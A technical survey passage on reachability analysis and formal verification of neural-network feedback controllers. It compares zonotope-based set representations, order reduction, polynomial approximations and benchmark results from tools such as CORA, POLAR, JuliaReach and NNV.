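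Restructuring does not restore the dependencies that reduction removed. As with shrink wrapping for Taylor models, the new factors describe the current state instead of the starting state, but they let later steps track the old errors exactly. This helps most when the errors have become large and the plant is strongly nonlinear. In a nearly linear plant, independent generators already pass through each step almost exactly, so restructuring enlarges the set for little benefit.

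The algorithm compares the volumes of two boxes, one around the independent part of the set and one around the dependent part, and restructures the set if their ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. A low threshold can improve accuracy, but if it is too low, the repeated enlargement outweighs the benefit.

Each restructuring also adds one dependent factor per state variable, and Kochdumper and Althoff suggest a limit of 50 factors. A plant with six state variables and six starting factors reaches 48 after seven restructurings, unless reduction has removed some. The next restructuring would exceed the limit, so the algorithm has to turn older factors into independent ones, possibly including those of the starting state.

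### The limits in use

Kochdumper and Althoff recommend a default limit of 50 generators per state variable for the plant analysis. This would be 300 for the cruise-control problem, which has six state variables. Their own experiments used the following limits.

| Plant | State variables | Generators per state variable | Dependent factors | Restructuring threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.01 |
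| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Gene regulation network | 12 to 48 | 10 | 50 | 1 |

The oscillator provides the most direct evidence on reduction, because plain zonotopes, the 2013 form of polynomial zonotopes and the sparse form all had the same limit on generators. Even with this limit, only the sparse form enclosed the loop tightly enough to prove it stable without splitting. It took 16.5 seconds, compared with 9.3 for plain zonotopes.

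Tighter limits were enough for the other two plants. With at most 40 generators, the method proved all the requirements for the spacecraft in 10.1 seconds. The gene regulation network with 48 state variables took 122 seconds.

None of these plants has a neural controller, which would add its own errors in every control cycle. No published experiment appears to vary CORA's generator limits in a closed loop with a neural network. Such an experiment would have to distinguish between two limits, because CORA has one for the network and another for the plant analysis. A limit that is loose for six state variables can be very restrictive for a hidden layer of 50 or 100 neurons.

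### Relaxing exponents before reducing

Ladner and Althoff try to make reduction less harmful by simplifying the polynomial first. Between −1 and 1, powers of the same factor are close if their exponents are both even or both odd. The largest difference is 0.25 between α⁴ and α², and 0.07 between α¹² and α¹⁰. If two monomials differ only in such an exponent, the method replaces the higher power with the lower one, merges the two generators and covers the difference with a new independent generator.

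The method helps with the earlier example of two nearly cancelling generators:

(2, 2) + (1, 2)α₁α₂⁴ + (−1, 3)α₁α₂².

Changing α₂⁴ to α₂² gives

(2, 2) + (0, 5)α₁α₂² + (0.25, 0.5)β.

The zonotope enclosure is now exact in the first coordinate, where it was eight times too wide. Its range in the second coordinate widens slightly, from [−3, 7] to [−3.5, 7.5], but its area falls from 20 to 5.

The method is sound because the new generator covers the largest difference between the two powers. The other factors in the monomial lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by them cannot make the difference larger. If all the exponents are even, the difference always has the same sign, so after the centre is moved, a generator half as long is enough.

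The printed formula moves the centre in the wrong direction. For example, α⁴ − α² lies between −1/4 and 0, but the formula gives a range from 0 to 1/4. Reversing the shift makes the enclosure sound. This correction matters for a safety proof, although it does not change the volumes in Ladner and Althoff's experiments.

The method removes one dependent generator for each independent one it adds, so the total number of generators stays the same. It therefore prepares the set for reduction but does not replace the reduction step. For each generator, a greedy algorithm looks for the replacement with the smallest difference, and a threshold sets the lowest exponent the algorithm may use. A low threshold simplifies the polynomial more but adds larger errors. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the set.

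Ladner and Althoff tested the method on a network for handwritten digits, after replacing it with a smaller network that has guaranteed error bounds. Neither a plain zonotope nor an unsplit polynomial zonotope could verify the chosen image. Splitting the polynomial zonotope's output set verified it in 23.2 seconds, while exponent relaxation took 0.27 seconds and needed no splitting.

A broader test used random networks whose approximations the verifier had refined five times. The table gives the size of each enclosure after relaxation and reduction, divided by its size after reduction alone. In the last column, the comparison is with an enclosure that the verifier tightened by recursive splitting. Each value is an average over 50 runs.

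| Network | Zonotope area, main two directions | Volume of the box | Extent in random directions | Volume of the box, compared with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 2–10–2 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| Sigmoid, 10–50–50–50–10 | 0.26 | 0.0009 | 0.51 | 0.003 |
| ReLU, 2–10–2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 4.1 |
| ReLU, 10–50–50–50–10 | 0.19 | 0.0004 | 0.42 | 802 |

The volume ratios are extreme because the output has ten dimensions. A ratio of 0.0004 means that each side of the box is a little under half as long, and 802 means almost twice as long. Relaxation thus removes a large part of the loss, but splitting still gives much tighter boxes for the ReLU networks.

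Repeated refinement creates high powers, which the method can merge with little error, so the tests favour the method. A controller with one or two quadratic layers has mostly low powers, which differ more from each other and so add more error when merged. All the tests were open-loop. In a closed loop, every relaxation would also replace part of the set's dependence on the starting state with an independent error.

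### Constraints and generators in constrained zonotopes

The description of a constrained zonotope can grow through added generators or added constraints. Robbins and colleagues note that sets with hundreds or thousands of each are common in practice.

The easiest approach is to avoid adding useless constraints. Raghuraman and Koeln use interval arithmetic to test whether a cutting plane would remove anything from the set, much as CORA uses it to bound factors during input refinement. The test was right for all 100 random cutting planes they tried, 39 of which missed the set. It did not require solving a linear program, and only 13 cases needed more than one pass.

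To remove an existing constraint, the verifier solves it for one factor and substitutes the result wherever that factor appears. This eliminates one constraint and one generator. The substitution enforces the equation, so the only information lost is the requirement that the eliminated factor lie between −1 and 1.

Removing a generator and a constraint from a constrained zonotope is exact if the limits on the other factors already keep the removed factor between -1 and 1. Raghuraman and Koeln intersect a diamond with a square that lies inside it, and the result has four generators and two constraints. Two removals recover the square, with two generators and no constraints. They repeated the test with 100 random shapes in place of the square. In 45 cases the shape lay inside the diamond, and the method recovered it exactly each time.

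In other cases the set grows, and the choice of factor determines how. Take the earlier triangle around a ReLU neuron on [−1, 1]:

x = β₁,  y = 0.5β₁ + 0.25 + 0.25β₂,

−2β₁ − β₂ = −1 + 2β₃,  2β₁ − β₂ = −1 + 2β₄.

The verifier can remove the first equation, which stands for y ≥ 0, by solving it for β₃ or for β₂.

| Eliminated factor | Remaining set | Area | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | triangle | 0.5 | [0, 1] |
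| β₃ | quadrilateral | 0.75 | [−0.5, 1] |
| β₂ | parallelogram | 1 | [0, 1] |

Eliminating β₃ removes the condition y ≥ 0, so the set includes negative outputs again. Eliminating β₂ keeps that condition but removes the upper edge of the triangle. This second set has a larger area than the first, but it is the better choice if the next neuron takes only y as input. In the earlier example of a triangle with three generators and one constraint, removing the constraint doubles the area from 11 to 22, which is the area of the unconstrained hexagon.

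*Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019) describes an algorithm that chooses which factor to eliminate by estimating the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the enlarged set extends beyond the old one. With n_g generators and n_c constraints, the work of removing one constraint grows with (n_g + n_c)³. Suppose all 100 neurons of the cruise controller need a triangle in one control cycle. Each triangle adds three generators and two constraints, so a starting box with six generators grows to a set with 306 generators and 200 constraints. Removing a single constraint then takes on the order of 100 million operations.

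To remove generators but keep the constraints, the verifier stacks each generator on its column of the constraint matrix. It treats the resulting longer vectors as the generators of an ordinary zonotope and reduces that zonotope. The result needs at least one generator per state variable and one per constraint, so the verifier could remove at most 100 of the 306 generators before it has to remove constraints.

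Boxing in this larger space also loosens the constraints. Suppose x = β₁ + 0.2β₂, and the constraint β₁ + 0.2β₂ = 0.5β₃ limits x to [−0.5, 0.5]. If the verifier boxes the generator of β₂, two independent factors replace β₂, one in x and one in the constraint, so x can reach 0.9. Here the verifier could instead merge the generators of β₁ and β₂, which are parallel, but generators are rarely parallel when there are several state variables.

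Raghuraman and Koeln measured the loss of volume only for reduced sets that lie inside the original. In one planar example, they removed a constraint and a generator and scaled the result to fit, which left about 74% of the original area. Such sets are useful for designing controllers, but a safety proof needs a set that contains the original. Scott and colleagues measured reduced sets of this second type and found a 5% excess with three constraints, though for linear systems without a neural network.

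## What makes an enclosure tight

Order reduction does little harm if it removes only what contributes least to a set's tightness, so a verifier needs to know where the tightness comes from. It could come from the type of set, from the polynomial that replaces each activation function, or from the dependencies that the verifier keeps between quantities. For a single ReLU neuron on [−1, 1], three common enclosures have these areas:

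| Enclosure | Set that can represent it | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Linear band | zonotope | 1 |
| Triangle | constrained zonotope or star set | 0.5 |
| Closed-form quadratic band | polynomial zonotope | 0.5 |

Linear constraints and curvature each halve the area, but tightness does not depend only on the type of set. A polynomial zonotope can represent both the linear band, with area 1, and the quadratic that regression finds, with area 0.3, so its tightness depends on the polynomial. The area for one neuron does not reliably predict tightness for a whole network, because the closed form usually encloses the image of a ReLU network more tightly than regression does.

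The type of set limits which dependencies a verifier can keep. A convex set can keep linear dependencies, as in the symbolic zonotopes of Trapiello and colleagues. A nonlinear dependency, such as the one between α and α², bends the set, so no convex set can keep it. Replacing a polynomial zonotope with a plain one therefore removes both the curvature and the nonlinear dependencies.

### Images of random networks

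Kochdumper and colleagues compared four types of set on three randomly generated networks, one each with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. Each network had two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and the input set was the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The comparison consists of plots that show the enclosures around the exact image.

Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes could handle all three networks. The star-set method worked only for ReLU and the Taylor-model method only for sigmoid and tanh, so these two were never compared on the same network. Polynomial zonotopes gave the tightest enclosures in all three plots. Zonotopes and star sets gave convex enclosures of nonconvex images. Taylor models followed the curved outline to some extent but were less precise than polynomial zonotopes.

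Kochdumper and colleagues give two reasons why polynomial zonotopes did better than Taylor models. Polynomial zonotopes represent the errors as a zonotope, which avoids the rapid growth of an interval remainder, and a quadratic fitted by regression is usually more accurate than a Taylor expansion.

In such a shallow network, the choice of polynomial probably had the larger effect. The starting set has no remainder, so if the output layer is linear, as is common, the errors of the 50 neurons pass through only one linear map. A polynomial zonotope keeps these errors as 50 generators in the plane, while a Taylor model encloses them in an axis-aligned box. If the generators point in random directions, they form nearly a disc, and the box around a disc has only 1.27 times its area. By contrast, the error range of a second-order Taylor expansion of tanh on [−1, 1] is more than four times as wide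 as that of a polynomial fitted by regression, which makes every generator more than four times as long.

The plots are not enough to determine what makes an enclosure tight. Kochdumper and colleagues report no areas for the plotted sets and test only one small network per activation function. The methods also differ in several ways at once. On the ReLU network, for example, the star set method encloses each neuron with a triangle, while the polynomial zonotope method uses a quadratic band, so both the set representation and the neuron enclosure change. The test has no feedback loop, so it also gives no information about dependencies between states and inputs.

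### One set, two polynomials

In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar published a comparison of two versions of their verifier that differ only in how they approximate nonlinear functions. Both use polynomial zonotopes with the same arithmetic, order reduction, step size and polynomial degree. One version replaces each nonlinear function with a Taylor polynomial around the midpoint of its input range. The other uses a Chebyshev polynomial, which matches the function at points spread over the whole range, with more of them near the ends. Both versions are sound because they add a guaranteed bound on the approximation error.

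If the dynamics are already polynomial, there is nothing to replace, so the two versions must agree. Xie and Alanwar checked this in 280 pairs of runs on the Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators, and the difference was exactly zero in every pair. Any difference on other systems must therefore come from the polynomial and its error bound.

Taylor polynomials can fail on wide input ranges, even for a smooth function such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The sigmoid is smooth for every real x, but its denominator is zero at certain complex numbers, called poles, and those nearest the real line are πi and −πi. A Taylor series around a midpoint m converges only inside a disc that reaches to the nearest pole, at distance d from m. The disc covers the input range [m − w, m + w] only if w is less than d. On a wider range, adding terms eventually makes the polynomial worse.

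For Chebyshev polynomials, an ellipse takes the place of the disc. Its two foci are the ends of the input range, and it must not contain a pole. The ellipse can be as flat as necessary, so one always fits between the poles, however wide the range is. If the poles lie directly above and below the midpoint, each additional degree divides the error by roughly

ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

Because ρ is always greater than 1, the error eventually shrinks as the degree increases, but wider ranges need higher degrees. For the sigmoid, ρ is 2.06 when w = 4 and only 1.17 when w = 20, so the wider range needs more than four times the degree for similar accuracy.

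Xie and Alanwar prove that, for an error tolerance tol and a high degree N, the widest half-width a Taylor polynomial can certify is about d · tol^(1/N). As N grows, this limit approaches d but does not pass it. For the sigmoid centred at zero, with a tolerance of one millionth, their measurements give these half-widths:

| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.42 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 2.08 | 5.1 |
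| 48 | 2.37 | 5.7 |

The cap applies to high degrees and tight tolerances. A low-degree Taylor polynomial can cover a range wider than d if the verifier accepts a large error.

### The sigmoid on [−4, 4]

On this range w is 4 and d is π, so the range extends past the disc. The Taylor coefficients shrink as the degree rises, but at the edge of the range, x = 4, each is multiplied by a higher power of 4. The terms of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 therefore grow, with sizes 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60 and alternating signs. The Taylor polynomial of degree 10 gives about 4.4 at this point, while the sigmoid is 0.98. The Chebyshev coefficients of the same degrees fall from 0.56 to 0.001.

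The largest errors on [−4, 4], including those of the Bernstein polynomials that POLAR can use, are as follows.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 3.46 | – | 0.00044 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

Bernstein polynomials also use the whole range and do not diverge, but they improve slowly as their degree increases. Most of the practical difference therefore comes from fitting the polynomial over the whole range instead of at one point.

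CORA already does this for networks when it uses regression. On [−4, 4], its ten-sample regression has an error of at most 0.10, versus 0.52 for the second-order Taylor expansion. Xie and Alanwar group CORA with the Taylor-based tools, which is accurate for its plant analysis but not for its regression-based controller enclosure.

The position of the poles also shows where the choice of polynomial matters most. A tanh neuron has poles at a distance of π/2 from the origin, so an input range wider than [−1.57, 1.57] exceeds the cap. Some controllers switch smoothly between two modes with a gate σ(x/τ), where σ is the sigmoid and a small τ makes the switch sharp. The gate's nearest poles are √(m² + π²τ²) from the set's midpoint m, so the cap is smallest when the set is centred on the switching point, m = 0.

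Xie and Alanwar show that Chebyshev polynomials can at most about double the certified width for sine, cosine and the exponential function, which have no poles. They found no advantage for ReLU networks. The two versions tied on a closed-loop ReLU controller, and Chebyshev did slightly worse on single ReLU layers, with ratios of 0.85 to 0.89.

### How much of the advantage reaches the closed loop

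The Taylor polynomial's error for the sigmoid is 22 times the Chebyshev polynomial's at degree 4 when the half-width equals the distance to the pole. Xie and Alanwar then measured the widest starting set each version could follow through a full closed-loop run without the enclosure diverging. The table gives the Chebyshev width divided by the Taylor width.

| System | Function to replace | Ratio |
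|---|---|---|
| TORA with neural controllers | sigmoid, tanh | 1.25–1.67 |
| Oscillator with rational damping | 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Oscillator with a smooth switch | sigmoid gate | 1.09–1.16 |
| Pendulum | sine | 1.07–1.16 |
| Cruise control with a neural controller | tanh | 1.05 |
| Planar orbit | x^(−3/2) | 1.02 |
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators | none | 1.000 |

Very little of the factor of 22 is left, but even a small advantage can decide whether a proof succeeds. In one test, the oscillator with rational damping had to stay within a given region for 100 steps and end near the origin. From one starting set, the Taylor enclosure diverged at step 17, while the Chebyshev enclosure proved both requirements. The same happened with the smooth switch, except that the Taylor enclosure diverged at step 21.

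The published benchmarks did not reach this regime. Xie and Alanwar ran TORA with its sigmoid and tanh controllers, cruise control with a tanh controller, and a smaller sigmoid benchmark. Both versions proved every property, and at the published starting sets their enclosures agreed to eight significant digits. The neurons' input ranges were evidently so narrow that either polynomial was accurate enough.

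On TORA, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions performed differently only when the starting set was much wider than the published one. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor version failed at about 76 times the published width and the Chebyshev version at about 102 times. With the tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181. Doubling the Taylor degree to 8 did not raise that version's limit for either controller. The Chebyshev limits were 1.34 and 1.67 times the Taylor limits, but at starting sets far larger than anyone had asked a verifier to handle on this benchmark.

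The safety requirement can also make the difference irrelevant. When Xie and Alanwar required each TORA state variable to stay between −2.5 and 2.5 (the benchmark's own limits are −2 and 2), the two versions certified the same starting set, because a larger one would have let the true system leave the safe region. The Chebyshev version could certify a larger set only after they relaxed the limits to ±4 or beyond.

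Splitting the set also lets the Taylor version recover much of the Chebyshev version's advantage. For the oscillator with rational damping, the Taylor version succeeded after one split on a set slightly smaller than the largest that the Chebyshev version could handle whole. For still larger sets, the Taylor version needed three parts where the Chebyshev version needed two, and four where it needed three. These tests always split along the widest dimension, which favours splitting when one direction causes most of the difficulty.

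All these certificates apply to discrete-time maps. Xie and Alanwar replace the plant's differential equation with one Runge–Kutta step, a standard numerical formula, and their enclosure does not include the formula's error or the motion between steps. These omissions affect both versions equally, so the comparison is fair, but a proof for the continuous plant would need to include both the error and the motion.

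### Error bounds, boxes and generator limits

The tightness of an enclosure depends on the guaranteed error bound as well as the polynomial. For each function, Xie and Alanwar compute several sound bounds and keep the smallest. In early experiments, the Taylor bounds for sigmoid gates were 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors, and the closed-loop ratios were 1.33 to 1.38. After they added tighter bounds, the ratios fell to between 1.09 and 1.22. Much of the apparent advantage of Chebyshev polynomials therefore came from the verifier's loose bounds on the Taylor error.

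On the pendulum with large swings, the final Taylor version certified starting sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as those certified by TMJets, the Taylor-model method in JuliaReach. However, TMJets solves a harder problem because it encloses the continuous motion.

The closed-loop gains also stayed small because both versions enclose the set in a new box at every step. In the runs with the smooth switch, simulated trajectories stayed within a width of 1 and contracted to a point. Yet at high degrees, both enclosures grew without bound once the box reached a width of about 1. Since the true system was contracting and both polynomials were accurate, Xie and Alanwar attribute the growth to the repeated boxing. A sharper switch lowered the limit for both versions almost equally, although they had predicted that it would increase the Chebyshev version's advantage.

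An enclosure can be much wider than the true set even with a good polynomial. On TORA, with a starting set 82 times the published width, the Taylor and Chebyshev enclosures differed by at most 10% for the first five control cycles. The Taylor enclosure then grew faster in each cycle and diverged at the tenth. The Chebyshev enclosure did not diverge in any of the ten cycles, but it was eight times as wide as the true set.

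A better way to pass the set to the next step might remove this limit. Xie and Alanwar suggest storing a matrix with the box so the box can rotate with the motion, much as preconditioning does for Taylor models. They leave this to future work, so the diagnosis is based on the simulated trajectories, not on a run without the boxing.

Limiting the number of generators did far less damage in their open-loop tests. These tests used tanh networks with layers of 200 neurons, trained to classify points in the plane, with classes arranged in three spiral arms. They measured the certified area, the share of the plane where a verifier could prove that small input changes leave the class unchanged. Each layer adds about 200 error generators. Reducing them to at most 128 never lowered the certified area by more than 1.3 percentage points, because the removed generators were tiny. Rotating the box around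 the removed generators did not help, and on an overtrained network it reduced the certified area by up to 14 points. The errors start out parallel to the axes, so an unrotated box already fits them exactly.

This result may not hold under feedback, where errors return to the network. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports that, for plain zonotopes passed repeatedly through a network, raising the limit from 20 to 200 generators per dimension shrank the enclosure after 20 steps by a factor of about ten.

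The polynomial mattered more than the generator limit in the spiral tests, though only for large input changes. The table gives the share of the plane that each version left uncertified for the network with six hidden layers.

| Largest change in each input | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 19.1% | 18.0% |
| 0.12 | 35.9% | 31.2% |
| 0.18 | 58.0% | 52.0% |

For a smaller network with three hidden layers and changes of up to 0.12, the shares were 24.7% and 23.6%. Splitting each input set once reduced the Taylor share to 22.1%, a larger reduction than the better polynomial gave.

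The Chebyshev enclosure's advantage also shrinks with depth. In single layers of 16 tanh neurons, the Taylor enclosure was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev enclosure for inputs with a half-width of 0.5, and 45.7 times as wide for a half-width of 6. After two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3. Many tools replace a diverging polynomial with the interval [−1, 1], which always contains the output of tanh. Xie and Alanwar deliberately left out this safeguard, which would hide the extreme single-layer ratios but also discard the dependencies between neurons.

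One test used a classifier for handwritten digits with six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, and changed the images by a common shift in brightness of up to 0.3 and a common change in contrast of up to 30%. Interval arithmetic, which keeps no dependencies, certified none of these changes for any of the 60 test images. The Taylor and Chebyshev versions, which keep dependencies, both certified some of them, and the Chebyshev version certified on average 1.12 times as large a share as the Taylor version.

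### Changing the dependencies

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on a quadrotor, varying the polynomial and the treatment of errors separately. For the smallest starting set, symbolic remainders tightened the enclosure much more than Bernstein polynomials did. Symbolic remainders preserve the linear dependencies of the errors inside the network.

The choice of polynomial mattered more when the starting set was wider. When the set's radius was doubled to 0.1, plain Taylor arithmetic of order 2 could no longer complete the 50 control cycles. Bernstein polynomials alone gave a remainder of 0.010, and symbolic remainders alone gave 0.0023. Adding Bernstein polynomials to symbolic remainders roughly halved the remainder, to 0.0011.

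POLAR selected the Bernstein polynomial for fewer than 10% of the neurons in every run. Huang and colleagues explain that the two kinds of polynomial are about equally accurate on narrow input ranges. This agrees with the tie that Xie and Alanwar found at the published starting sets. It also suggests that tracking dependencies and using better polynomials partly substitute for each other, because a verifier that keeps its sets narrow by tracking dependencies rarely reaches the ranges where a better polynomial would help.

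Wang and colleagues made a coarser comparison, between POLAR-Express and a pairing of the network verifier α,β-CROWN with Flow*, a Taylor-model tool for plants. The pairing gives relatively tight bounds on the controller's outputs but passes them to the plant as intervals, which don't record how the outputs depend on the state. POLAR-Express keeps track of the dependence on the starting state. It settled all 29 problems in the main comparison, while the pairing settled only 2, both by showing that the property was false. On cruise control, POLAR-Express needed less than 3 seconds, while the pairing ran for 1,806 seconds without a result, partly because large sets slow down every later step.

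This is strong evidence that tight output bounds are not enough in a feedback loop. It is weaker evidence for the effect of dependencies alone, because POLAR-Express also encloses the network differently, and its developers, Wang and colleagues, chose the settings for the competing tools.

### Which explanation each experiment can isolate

The experiments differ in how many things they change at once.

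| Experiment | What changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Images of random networks | set, polynomial and form of the remainder | how much each contributes |
| Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials | polynomial and its error bound | the effect of a different set or of keeping more dependencies |
| POLAR with and without its two additions | polynomial and error dependencies, separately | the effect of the set, since every run uses Taylor models |
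| α,β-CROWN with Flow* against POLAR-Express | dependencies and network enclosure | whether the dependencies alone explain the gap |

Only the POLAR experiment measures the effects of the polynomial and the dependencies separately in the same closed loop with a neural controller. The dependencies mattered more, even though they covered only the errors inside the network. The experiments of Xie and Alanwar suggest the same, because most of the accuracy gained from a better polynomial was lost in the boxes used between steps.

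The type of set remains the least tested explanation for tightness. Althoff's 2013 experiment with the ageing model isolated it, and the polynomial zonotope avoided the splitting that the plain zonotope needed. However, that model had no neural controller, and the plain zonotope lost its curvature and its nonlinear dependencies together, so the experiment did not separate their effects. A comparable test for neural feedback would run CORA's closed loop twice with the same quadratics. Both runs would keep the linear factors, but one would enclose the curved terms in new independent generators.

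## Better sets or more splitting: results on shared benchmarks

Splitting the starting set and analysing each part with a simple set is faster than analysing the whole with one richer set if the number of parts is below the ratio of the two running times. For example, if the richer analysis takes 10 seconds and each simple one takes 0.1 seconds, splitting is faster with fewer than 100 parts. Shared benchmarks give an idea of these numbers in practice, although they compare whole tools rather than just the sets.

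### Times from different machines

Kochdumper and colleagues compared their polynomial zonotopes with six other tools on 18 combinations of plant and controller. The table gives times in seconds, first for the fastest other tool and then for polynomial zonotopes. B1 to B5 are small test systems with two or three state variables.

| System | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | – | 23 / 2 | 25 / 8 |
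| B2 | – | 8 / 1 | 3 / failed |
| B3 | – | 37 / 3 | 38 / 3 |
| B4 | – | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| B5 | – | 25 / 2 | 31 / 2 |
| Cruise control | 1 / 2 | – | 312 / 2 |
| Unicycle-model car | 93 / 3 | – | – |
| Airplane | 29 / 7 | – | – |
| Single pendulum | 1 / 1 | – | – |

The remaining system was TORA, the cart with a rotating mass. Polynomial zonotopes took 13 seconds with its ReLU controller, compared with 30 for the fastest other tool. They took 1 second each with the sigmoid and tanh controllers, while Verisig 2.0 took 83 seconds with sigmoid and 70 with tanh.

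Polynomial zonotopes were the fastest in 15 of the 18 cases. They tied on the single pendulum and were slightly slower than JuliaReach on cruise control with a ReLU controller. They failed to prove the property on the tanh version of B2, as did three other tools, while POLAR proved it in 3 seconds. A richer set can therefore fail even on a small problem, since B2 has only two state variables and a controller with two layers of 20 neurons.

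Kochdumper and colleagues took the other tools' times from the papers of Schilling, Ivanov, Huang and their colleagues because each team had tuned its own tool. The times therefore come from different machines. A faster processor could explain a difference between 4 seconds and 1, but hardly one between 312 and 2. Memory can matter even more. In the tests of Huang and colleagues, the star-set tool NNV used up all 8 GB on most problems and never finished.

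Published run times also become outdated quickly. On the ReLU version of B5, Wang and colleagues report 7.1 seconds for POLAR and 1.8 seconds for its successor, POLAR-Express.

### Four tools on one server

The yearly ARCH competition has run all tools on shared hardware since 2023. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or starting conditions. The table shows the times, in seconds, that Sasaki and colleagues report for the main continuous-time problems. It leaves out immrax, which analysed a different kind of feedback. Where a tool split the starting set, the number of parts is in brackets. A dash means no listed result.

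| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| TORA, tanh | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
| Unicycle-model car | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | undecided |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
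| Navigation, standard controller | 412 (recursive) | 135 (640) | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | undecided |
| CartPole | smaller set only | undecided | – |

The competition also included problems in which the system violates its specification. One trajectory is enough to prove a violation, so these results are of little use for comparing types of sets.

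On the easy problems, the choice of set hardly matters. JuliaReach does not record which control input belongs to which state, yet it took less than 0.2 seconds for each of the smooth TORA controllers, where the starting ranges are only 0.02 to 0.03 wide. Attitude control has six uncertain variables, but each range is only 0.01 wide, and all three tools proved the property within 8 seconds.

### Where one rich set was faster

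The quadrotor benchmark gives the strongest evidence for using richer set representations. Six of the quadrotor's twelve state variables start between −0.4 and 0.4, and the controller must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds, or 50 control cycles. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 1,024 parts and took about a hundred times as long, even though it analysed the parts in parallel.

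CORA needed curved sets to succeed. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) report in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* that CORA's 2023 entry, like Ladner and Althoff's own test, succeeded only with refinement beyond linear approximations. The proof took 358 seconds.

CROWN-Reach split the ranges of the three position variables into eight pieces each and the range of one velocity into two. The positions affect the quadrotor's motion only through the controller, so most of the splitting seems to have compensated for imprecision in the network's enclosure or in its link to the plant.

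JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property in about 10 seconds, but only for starting ranges of ±0.004, a hundred times narrower than required. Covering the full set with boxes of this size would take 100⁶ boxes, or a trillion. At 10 seconds each, they would take one processor core about 300,000 years. Larger boxes might also work, but the calculation shows why splitting cannot make up for an analysis that is much too coarse when many variables are uncertain.

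### Where splitting was faster

The double pendulum with the less robust controller gives the opposite result. Its four state variables start between 1 and 1.3 and must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second. CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds without proving or disproving the property. CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 seconds with 225 parts, and JuliaReach proved it in 825 seconds with 72 parts.

The double pendulum result is weaker evidence against polynomial zonotopes than it looks, because CORA can also split. It spent 412 seconds doing so on the standard navigation controller. Sasaki and colleagues don't mention trying this on the double pendulum, where polynomial zonotopes with a few splits might have succeeded. The result does show that polynomial zonotopes alone were not precise enough with the chosen settings.

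On TORA with the ReLU controller, moderate splitting was fastest. CROWN-Reach divided the ranges of two variables to get 12 parts and finished in 2.9 seconds, while CORA took 9 seconds. JuliaReach, whose enclosures of this controller are coarser, needed 240 parts and 66 seconds.

The running time of a split analysis also depends on how many parts run at once. JuliaReach processed its 240 parts one after another. On the competition server's 64 cores, they could ideally finish in little more than a second, faster than both other tools. If JuliaReach also processed the double pendulum's 72 parts in sequence, 64 cores could reduce its 825 seconds to about 23, again less than CROWN-Reach took. With a single set, less of the work can run in parallel, because each control cycle has to wait for the previous one.

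### Star sets in the 2025 competition

NNV did not take part in 2026, but *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives its results on the same benchmarks and hardware. Times are in seconds, with the number of parts in brackets where reported.

| Problem in 2025 | NNV | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 27 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| TORA, ReLU | 25 | 9.7 | 232 (240) |
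| TORA, tanh | 64 (768) | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 118 (384) | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Single pendulum | 99 (1,400) | 3.8 | 11 (12) |

NNV did best relative to JuliaReach on the TORA problem with a ReLU controller, where the report mentions no splitting for NNV. The triangle relaxation in NNV's star sets is tighter than the band in JuliaReach's zonotopes, which may have made the 240 parts unnecessary. For the smooth controllers, NNV needed hundreds of parts, while CORA and JuliaReach needed no splitting.

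NNV left the unicycle-model car, attitude control, the quadrotor, the double pendulum, spacecraft docking and CartPole undecided. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the conservativeness of the approach. Part of the cause is likely that NNV loses the dependence between state and control input when it passes its star sets to CORA's plant analysis. The attitude control result supports this explanation, because the three tools with other network analyses proved that benchmark without splitting. But JuliaReach loses the dependence too, so this loss cannot be the only cause.

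### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark has two controllers that differ only in how they were trained, with the same plant and specification for both. A robot starts near (3, 3), with both coordinates uncertain by ±0.1. It has to avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal region around the origin after 6 seconds, or 30 control cycles. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output layer.

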